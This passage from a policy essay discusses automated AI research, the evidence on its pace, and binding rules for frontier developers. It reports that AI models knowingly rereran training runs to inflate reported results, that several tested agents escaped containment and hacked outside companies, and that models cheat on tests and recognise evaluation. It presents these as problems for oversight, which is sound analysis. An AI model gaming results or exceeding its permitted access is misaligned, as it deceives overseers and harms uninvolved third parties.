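| 8 times | 18 | 14.6 |
| 16 times | 24 | 17.7 |
| 128 times | 42 | 23.7 |

After two years, software is 16 times as efficient in the steady case and more than 128 times as efficient in the accelerating one. But the accelerating case completes its first two doublings only about a month sooner, with an average doubling time of 5.4 months instead of 6. AISI's estimated doubling time for cyber tasks changed by more than this 10% difference, from 4.7 months to 4.1, when AISI left out a single model. An evaluator could easily miss the acceleration until much of it had happened.

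In the accelerating case, the month of the nth doubling is

T(n) = 30 × (1 − 0.8^n)

This never reaches 30, however large n becomes, so the formula puts an unlimited number of doublings before month 30. In reality, something must slow the process down, and a forecaster has to guess when.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) focuses on the returns to software research. These returns, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research each month. If r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, but AI also works twice as fast, so the doubling time stays constant. If r is about 1.5, each doubling takes roughly 20% less time than the last, as in the table. If r is 0.75,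 each takes about 26% longer and progress slows.

Eth and Davidson also consider two physical limits. One is computing power, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the company can't run more experiments, most of the ideas have to wait, and progress depends on the supply of chips. The other is the time it takes to train a new model. If every doubling needed a three-month training run, no doubling could take less than three months. But in the example above, this limit would apply only from the fifth doubling, and would delay the 128-fold improvement by only about three months.

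### What AISI told the prime minister

In their four-page letter to Burnham of 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, described an accelerating trend of companies using AI to build their next models, according to The Straits Times. They thought this had brought recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement, much closer in recent months.

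Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the directors also cited how task lengths in AISI's cyber tests are doubling ever faster. One would expect this from a feedback loop, but it doesn't establish that there is one, because the expansion of reinforcement learning could also raise scores even if people still did all the research. The cause matters because a one-off increase in spending eventually stops speeding up progress, whereas a feedback loop can continue to do so.

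The directors wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They did not find that the techniques will fail. Faster research would make the evidence harder to collect. If evaluators need three months to test a safeguard and capabilities double every six months, developers are half a doubling ahead by the time the results come out. If capabilities double every two months, developers are one and a half doublings ahead, and the results describe a model about a third as capable as the current one.

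AISI's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter was dated, explains how companies currently divide AI research between people and AI systems. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing. AISI notes that the term "recursive self-improvement" often refers to full automation, without human intervention. By AISI's description, companies have not reached that point.

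AISI worries that automating AI development could bring forward abilities useful for hacking or biological misuse, and could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards. It adds that as AI does more of the development, each generation of models has more influence on the next. A fault that testers miss in one model might then affect the design of several later ones.

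AISI says the speed and extent of automation are uncertain, and accepts that there are reasons progress could slow as well as speed up. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) mentions two possible reasons for a slowdown: diminishing returns to research, and tasks that are hard to automate. Such tasks can strictly limit the overall speedup. If a quarter of the work still goes at human speed and nothing else can make up for it, research as a whole can go at most four times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest.

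GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, nevertheless thinks the feedback loop could overcome both. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and a company could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of an AI system in parallel. But the copies would need chips to run on and to test their ideas, so their number alone is a poor guide to the speed of progress.

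### The companies' own figures

GovAI reports that in August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier. Anthropic published the figure on 17 September, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

GovAI cites a September statement by OpenAI that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days to do. A system can routinely complete such tasks and still fail more often than not, and a researcher may have helped with the longer ones. A government would need to know the success rate and the amount of human help to interpret the claim.

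Even a success rate could mislead. It could rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learned which tasks agents do well and stopped giving them the others. It could also fail to rise when models improved if researchers gave better agents harder tasks. Anthropic's 26% also depends on what the company counts as high-level supervision.

Self-interest is a reason to discount these figures, as it is with company heads' forecasts. But the people close to the data don't seem to see them only as good news. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published its September data, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and mandatory safety rules. Pachocki is also one of the GovAI paper's many co-authors, so that paper and OpenAI's data are not fully independent sources.

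*AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that it might imminently meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, which makes the warning more credible than the same words in a blog post. But they can also sue over risks the company left out, so lawyers tend to include remote ones.

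### What outsiders have found

METR assessed Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before. This assessment is the closest thing to an outside check on the company's figures. Mowshowitz writes that METR thought most of the acceleration was probably due to AI's contribution to research. METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

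Doubling the speed of progress halves the doubling time. But one halving doesn't show that the doubling time is still shrinking, and some bottlenecks would appear only later. For example, a shortage of chips for experiments may not matter until AI produces good ideas faster than the company can test them. Anthropic also redacted some of the material, so other researchers can't fully check METR's reasoning.

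A direct test of whether AI can do a whole research project gave a much less dramatic result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI system teaches itself from its past mistakes.

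Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gains, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also exaggerated their success. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). A person has to check any research that may be misleading in this way, which uses up some of the time saved by automating it.

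Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still failed to match its results. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. The experiment covers only one discovery, chosen because it had worked, and most human researchers given the same 3,000 hours might also have failed to match it. The experiment is good evidence that AI could not yet replace a successful research team in autumn 2026, but weak evidence about how much AI was speeding up the teams that used it.

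### What a government can know

AISI can test a finished model without relying on its developer's claims, if it has access to the model. The feedback loop, however, depends on models that companies use internally before release. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, as METR's data implied in November, and a company uses a model for four months before releasing it, a government that waits for the release is more than one doubling behind. Earlier access depends on the company. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

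Even full access to a model would not show how a company uses it to do AI research. Two companies could have equally capable models, but one might let agents choose which experiments to run while the other had a person approve each one. Only the companies' records would show the difference.

AISI wrote its primer partly to explain what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of automation. GovAI and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes specific measurements. The right-hand column below gives a likely use for each.

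| Measurement | Who proposes it | What it could help a government judge |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI research AI itself does | GovAI and Anthropic | How close a company is to full automation |
| The pace of AI progress | GovAI | Whether the doubling time is shrinking |
| How a company divides its research spending or computing power | GovAI for spending, Anthropic for computing power | Whether experiments have become a bottleneck |
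| How well people can oversee agents and intervene | Anthropic | Whether human control is keeping up |
| Whether and how AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions | GovAI | Whether people still direct the research |

Frontier developers hold nearly all these data, so they would have to disclose them. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its three measurements. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor the figures, verify safety practices and report incidents. This would be a large improvement on self-reporting, but Anthropic's rivals don't have to copy it.

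GovAI wants governments to require the reporting and to supervise companies through embedded auditors. In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has also proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Disclosure would help much less if each company chose its own definitions. Suppose agents finish 90 short jobs while people finish 10 long ones, and both groups of jobs would take a person the same total time. AI then does 90% of the work measured by jobs, but 50% measured by hours. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way to track automation, named after the US government's database of what each occupation involves. A common list of research tasks would at least let a government compare companies.

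Better data might also narrow some disagreements among experts. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on how far the automation of AI development could go. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) describes the participants' disagreements, the assumptions behind them and the new evidence that could help resolve them. People who expect a shortage of computing power and people who don't may predict the same rapid gains at first, so capability scores alone won't settle their disagreement for some time. Figures on how long experiments wait for chips could settle it sooner.

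The data would have to arrive often. In the accelerating example, software becomes about five times as efficient in the first year and improves a further 30-fold in the second. A company that reported once a year could meet every deadline and still leave the government unaware of most of that change while it was happening.

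## What makes a rule binding

A government will probably need a law to get frequent figures on automated AI research in a common format. But a law can impose a duty and still leave a developer largely free to do as it likes. Whether a rule binds a developer depends on who has the duty, what they must do, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, CSET, 2025) similarly breaks policy proposals down into questions of why, what, who and how to govern. These questions also apply to voluntary schemes, such as the safety approach OpenAI published in 2023, which gave the company's Superalignment team the job of keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. Although the approach set out who would do what, no authority could penalise OpenAI when it later disbanded the team.

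### The four parts

Lawmakers usually decide who has the duty by setting a threshold. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, suggests covering every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Regulators could add others case by case down to 10^24, because better algorithms can make smaller models dangerous. Thresholds can also be financial, as in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill's July 2026 version, explains that an earlier draft counted only revenue, so it would not have covered a well-funded laboratory that trained frontier models but had nothing to sell. The July version also counted spending on AI development, and its top tier covered roughly five companies.

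The required action has to be specific enough for someone to tell whether a company took it. Ayobami objects to promises that a company "may pause development if necessary", and to Meta's use of "significant uplift" to define a high-risk model. Two companies could test similar models under such definitions and reach opposite conclusions. Banks had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they designed their own tests of whether they could survive a downturn. After Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, the Federal Reserve gave them common scenarios to test against.

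Some AI bills would require each developer to write a safety plan and comply with it, which rewards developers for writing undemanding plans. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations urged the Senate to let the government set the standards instead (ARI, 2026).

Someone other than the developer should check compliance. Ayobami notes that a council inside Google DeepMind reviews how the company applies its own safety framework. Google had promised to report its models' capabilities publicly, yet it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document that normally describes those capabilities.

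The consequences of a breach have to outweigh the gains. Suppose the fine is 3% of a company's annual turnover and the regulator detects one breach in three. The expected fine is then 1% of turnover, so a company that would make an extra 2% by releasing a model early still profits from breaking the rule. Doubling the chance of detection would deter the company as much as doubling the fine. State testing can help detect breaches, which is one reason it matters for enforcement as well as for drafting laws.

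### Six duties, from lightest to heaviest

The duties below are ordered only roughly from least to most constraining, because a risk threshold that no model will reach constrains a developer less than monthly testing does.

| Duty | What the developer still decides | What state assessments need to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | What the plan promises | A list of risks that every plan must cover |
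| Report incidents | How to prevent them | Known cases from which to define an incident |
| Give testers access | Whether to act on the results | Tests, and the computing budgets to run them with |
| Accept independent verification | Often, which approved verifier to hire | Trusted results against which to check the verifiers |
| Stay below a risk threshold | How to keep the risk down | Evidence linking test scores to likely harm |
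| Obey an order to stop | Nothing, for the model concerned | Current evidence that would stand up in court |

Publishing a plan is the easiest duty to introduce, and California's law already includes it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that lawmakers can borrow from reports that companies already publish. The weakness is that the company that writes the report also decides what to redact for security or commercial reasons. Khan suggests a fixed list of contents, a confidential full version for the regulator, and someone to settle disputes over redactions. Plans also go out of date. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 House draft would have required developers to review theirs at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days.

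A duty to report incidents, which Australia is planning, depends on how an incident is defined. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and Khan notes that four years later the definition was still not settled. AI incidents are similarly hard to define. AISI found that every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat at least sometimes, so a duty to report all cheating would overwhelm a regulator with trivial cases. A duty to report only deaths and injuries would have missed the attack on Hugging Face. Official studies of past incidents could help lawmakers set a threshold between these two extremes.

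Testers' access is much less useful if it begins only at release. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticises a 2025 Senate bill because it would create a federal testing programme without requiring disclosure before training or internal use. A law should also set the test conditions, because a low token limit can hide much of what a model can do. Without rules on token limits and safeguards, a developer could comply with the law while giving testers access from which they learned little.

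Independent verification relieves the government of some of the work, but someone has to pay the evaluators. Anthropic has pitched Congress a draft bill that would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico. That condition rules out payment for a good result, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could check for leniency by giving evaluators a model that a state body has already tested and comparing the results. Khan thinks the government might be faster and more independent if it did the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers.

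A risk threshold requires the strongest evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy doesn't show whether the model would meet this threshold, because nobody was defending that network. AISI's biology study comes closer, since it measured how much AI helped real people. But an official would still have to estimate how many people would try to make a weapon and how many could obtain the materials, and show that the danger was imminent. By the time an official could show all this, it might be too late to prevent the harm.

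Capability thresholds are easier to apply, but they depend on how capabilities are measured. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a draft of the SAFE AI Act would let the US testing centre require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Suppose a rule said that the time horizon on cyber tasks may not double in less than four months. A company whose models followed AISI's trend would comply if the tests used AISI's original limit of 2.5 million tokens, which gave a doubling time of 4.7 months. It would break the rule if the tests allowed 50 million tokens, which would cut the doubling time to about 2.9 months.

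A shutdown order constrains a developer most, and it may have to come quickly. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy took little more than five hours, so a periodic assessment would be too slow to trigger such an order. The department would need live warnings from the company, and results from earlier tests to judge how seriously to take them.

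### How the EU AI Act combines these duties

The European Union's AI Act includes most of these duties and has been law since 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those that are among the most capable and could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

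Providers of these models must:

- evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the models and the computers they run on against attack

The Act's wording is broad and does not specify how much testing is enough. Much of the detail is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign the code, but they can follow it to help demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Those that don't must demonstrate compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but still has the same duties under the Act. Using a code lets experts update technical details without a new law, but it also gives companies that help shape the code some influence over what the law means in practice.

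The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and make a provider restrict or withdraw it. British MPs listed the lack of comparable powers as one of their ten gaps. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company that withholds documents or refuses access to a model.

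### How scientists can start an investigation

The Act gives outside experts a formal role in enforcement. The European Commission has recruited 60 of them to a scientific panel, which advises the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models. The panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* reproduces the two grounds for an alert: the panel has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk.

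An alert on the second ground could give a company new duties. On either ground, the Commission may investigate after informing a board of representatives from the member states. The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, which suits a field where conclusive evidence often comes late. It can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company on its behalf, which neither Bengio's writers nor the UN's panel can do.

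The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, so the panel's influence depends on officials who may also worry about trade relations with the United States or Europe's access to the best models. The panel must at least put its reasons for an alert in writing, so officials who ignored it would find it harder to claim later that they weren't warned.

The Commission's early use of this mechanism went badly. The duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission's full powers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so the experts could cover only two of the twelve months.

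### The first inquiries and the research exemption

The summer's escapes were the Commission's first major test. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, announced in October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how their models are used. The Office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Office could repeat its request and back it with the threat of a fine, which is a practical difference between a binding rule and a promise of openness.

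On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any EU-based organisations.

Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a provider puts a model on the market. Some lawyers therefore doubt that it covers them. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter take the opposing view, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

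The Act gives that view some support by requiring providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That wording would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. But the two passages are also consistent if a provider must answer for risks that arose during development only once it releases the model. A model that never went on sale would then remain outside the Act. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though that phrase seems to refer to planned trials and not to a test that gets out by accident.

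The Commission's case would be stronger for any model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped. For other models, neither reading is clearly right, and the EU's courts may have to decide. If the exemption covers all testing before release, the Act will do little to regulate the internal models that companies use to automate AI research, despite its clear regulator and large fines.

### When a company breaks its own promise

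A voluntary commitment can become legally enforceable even without an AI law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and then skips the tests, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deceptive, even if no law required them.

The FTC is now investigating AI companies under this power. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands, each more than 50 pages long. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Investigators could use the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Later that month, Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding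 AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands do not establish that either company broke the law.

The US ban on deceiving consumers has all four parts of a binding rule. Companies that sell to American consumers must not mislead them, the FTC checks, and it can take action against those that do. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, which can turn that company's loose promise into a precise duty. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek fines.

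But the binding duty is to be honest rather than safe. A company that has made no promises about testing doesn't deceive anyone if it doesn't test. Companies can also protect themselves by adding conditions to their promises. Ayobami points out that Anthropic's 2025 safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. A company that openly reserved such a right would not be deceiving anyone by using it. Strict enforcement could even lead companies to promise less.

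The ban on unfair practices is broader because it covers serious harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, whatever the company promised. The FTC has used it against companies with poor data security. It might cover harm to people whose data an escaped agent exposed, but it works mainly after the harm has happened, so it is poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe.

### A compulsory test that nobody can fail

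In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law requiring the US testing centre to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan points out that the centre could not block a release, and that if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead without the results.

This testing requirement would be binding if Congress attached a penalty for refusing the test, but it would not prohibit the release of a dangerous model. A developer could learn that its model helps novices make biological weapons and lawfully release it the next day.

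The test would still have some value. Officials would learn about the danger before the public could use the model, and could warn hospitals or banks. The results might also matter in court, because a developer that released a model despite a bad result could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI's proposal mentions liability for severe harm, but Khan notes that it offers only a single principle and leaves others to develop a workable standard. Liability would also deter a company less if the damage could exceed everything it owned.

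The deadline makes the duty depend on the centre's staffing. Suppose five developers each release six models a year and a team needs six weeks to evaluate each model. Evaluating all 30 would take 180 weeks, so the centre would need at least four teams. With two, it could evaluate about 17 models a year, and developers could release the other 13 untested without breaking any rule. A government could weaken the law just by cutting the centre's budget.

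The SAFE AI Act would go much further. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time.

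## The argument from a risk report to a binding rule

The SAFE AI Act and similar bills assume that governments have good reason to bind developers. A risk report can't establish that alone, because a finding about what AI can do doesn't settle what a government should do about it. The argument for legislation needs four premises:

1. The reports show a credible chance of severe harm.
2. Waiting for conclusive evidence may mean acting too late.
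3. Recommendations and voluntary commitments won't secure the conduct needed to prevent the harm.
4. At least one available binding rule would prevent more harm than it causes.

If all four are true, governments should legislate. The official reports contain a lot of evidence of possible harm and some evidence that waiting is dangerous. Most of the reports describe voluntary practice without judging whether it is good enough, and their mandates usually stop them from comparing possible laws. Anyone who cites such a report as proof that AI needs binding rules needs other sources for the rest of the argument.

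### Is severe harm a credible possibility?

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that some risks from AI were already causing documented harm, while others were more uncertain but could be severe. AISI's November letter to Burnham was more alarming about human control of AI. Neither document gives a probability of catastrophe, and existing estimates are too unreliable to supply one. But a danger can be credible without a precise probability. In 2025 several companies added safeguards against biological misuse because they could not rule it out in their own tests.

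Some academics doubt the warnings about self-improving AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa thought that Anthropic's evidence, a growing share of code written by AI, showed only that the technology was helpful. "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't," he said. His reading of the code figures is reasonable, but it doesn't refute the premise. If progress may well speed up, the chance is not negligible. METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is also better evidence than the code figures.

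Another objection is that governments should understand AI's marginal risk before they create new rules, as Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024. Marginal risk is the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing computers. This demand is fair, and officials can meet it. AISI's virus study measured marginal risk directly by using a comparison group that had only the internet, though AISI's tests on simulated company networks have no such group.

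The evidence has also changed since the early debates. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (September 2024), written with people from industry, universities and civil society, concluded that frontier systems posed limited cyber and biological risks and did not yet justify restrictive regulation. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) describes "once-hypothetical risks" as concrete, citing that year's loss-of-control incidents and AI's discovery of critical software vulnerabilities. Microsoft isn't neutral, since it sells both AI and security software, but anyone can check the events it cites.

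### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma is that a government may impose a burdensome rule against a small danger, or may wait for proof that comes only when a disaster happens. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that either mistake is worse, so citing the dilemma only as a reason to act leaves out the first risk.

Which mistake is worse depends on the costs. Suppose a government could wait a year and then know for certain whether a danger is real. Let p be the chance that it is real, D the damage that a rule would prevent during that year if it is, and C the cost of the rule for the year. Acting now is better if

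p × D > C

For the £1 billion programme in the earlier example, p has to be above 2%. A reporting duty that costs £20 million and would prevent £5 billion of damage instead of £50 billion, because it only gives people some warning, needs p to be above just 0.4%. A light rule can therefore be worthwhile on much weaker evidence than a heavy one, even if it prevents far less harm.

The formula leaves out two things. A reporting duty also produces evidence, which is a further reason to act early. But governments rarely repeal a law after a year, so a mistaken rule may cost much more than C.

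It is also doubtful that waiting a year would settle the matter. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so another year of testing could still miss a dangerous capability. A good safety record is also weak evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) mentions the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A spacecraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would survive nine flights 39% of the time (0.9^9).

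Critics of precaution reply that, by this reasoning, even a tiny probability of harm would justify any restriction if D is large enough. They are right if one counts only the harm from AI, but their objection is much weaker once one also counts the harm from the rule, which can be large too. The case for acting early therefore always depends on which rule a government is considering.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

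Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, gave a similar reason that year for vetoing an AI safety bill. Casper and colleagues replied that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to get.

They argue that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the chatbot without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults a demographic group, but a model trained not to do so may still have subtler biases. Researchers' priorities also skew the evidence. A study of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they emphasised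 performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which demanded further research in order to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 17 authors on Bommasani's paper, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta, had undisclosed business affiliations. The paper later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but still didn't list them.

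The complaint about the failure to disclose is legitimate, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because by the 1960s researchers had studied large numbers of smokers who had died of lung cancer, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The comparison also doesn't fit the companies that now ask for regulation.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to introduce process regulation now, because doing so would produce the missing evidence.

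Casper and colleagues list 15 measures, such as requiring companies to register frontier systems, report their risk assessments, and document their security and shutdown procedures. They think companies won't write enough down unless the law makes them, because opposing lawyers could use an engineer's written warning against the company in court. They would also let courts compare a company's documents with those of its rivals, which would put a careless developer at a legal disadvantage. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures and partly adopted five. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

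Casper and colleagues anticipate two criticisms. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They answer that the leading companies have already promised to take the most burdensome ones. This answers the criticism for those companies but not for smaller ones, and an independent risk assessment costs far more than a registration form. The second criticism is that reporting duties lead to heavier rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the new evidence persuaded legislators, and supporters of evidence-based policy can hardly object to that.

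*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, supports the call for process regulation. It describes reporting by frontier developers as a way policymakers can help research.

The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. They disagree mainly about heavy duties, such as obeying an order not to release a model, rather than about whether companies should report what they know. Bommasani's paper also calls for incident reporting and monitoring, though it doesn't specify what regulators should do about them. Bommasani and Casper served together in the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, so they could evidently agree on a summary of the evidence while disagreeing about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts developers.

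### What the containment failures show

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most risk management was still voluntary, and the report did not assess whether it was adequate.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer. OpenAI also began monitoring its models' reasoning more closely and made it harder for them to reach the internet from a test.

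Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

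Voluntary practice failed to keep models contained. All four companies had published safety frameworks, but their models still attacked outsiders who had never agreed to take part in a test. Similar failures at four companies in one summer suggest a weakness in how the industry tests models, not just carelessness at one firm.

It partly worked as a means of informing the public. Anthropic's account explains both the technical error and the models' behaviour, which is more than Microsoft published about Bing Chat. OpenAI's disclosure may also have led its rivals to check their own records. OpenAI said it had introduced the new controls partly because an unreleased model posed a "critical" cyber security risk under its own framework, so a voluntary document influenced some very expensive decisions.

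But outsiders can't tell from the disclosures how often containment fails, because they don't know how many tests ran safely or how many escapes went unnoticed. A developer that reported nothing may have had no incidents or may have had some and not disclosed them. The companies may also have had less choice about disclosing than it seems, since a victim that discovered an attack could have made it public. A legal duty to report would deal with the first two problems if it required companies to record their tests as well as their failures.

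It is less clear that a law would have prevented the attacks. Anthropic connected its models to the internet by mistake, not to save money, and it already had strong reasons to avoid hacking strangers, so larger fines might not have changed much. An independent check that the test network was isolated could have caught the error, so the incidents are better evidence for compulsory inspection than for heavier penalties.

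### Why a company might not slow down alone

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, is a blunt critic of legal limits on the pace of AI development. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". According to Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, Sacks also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down.

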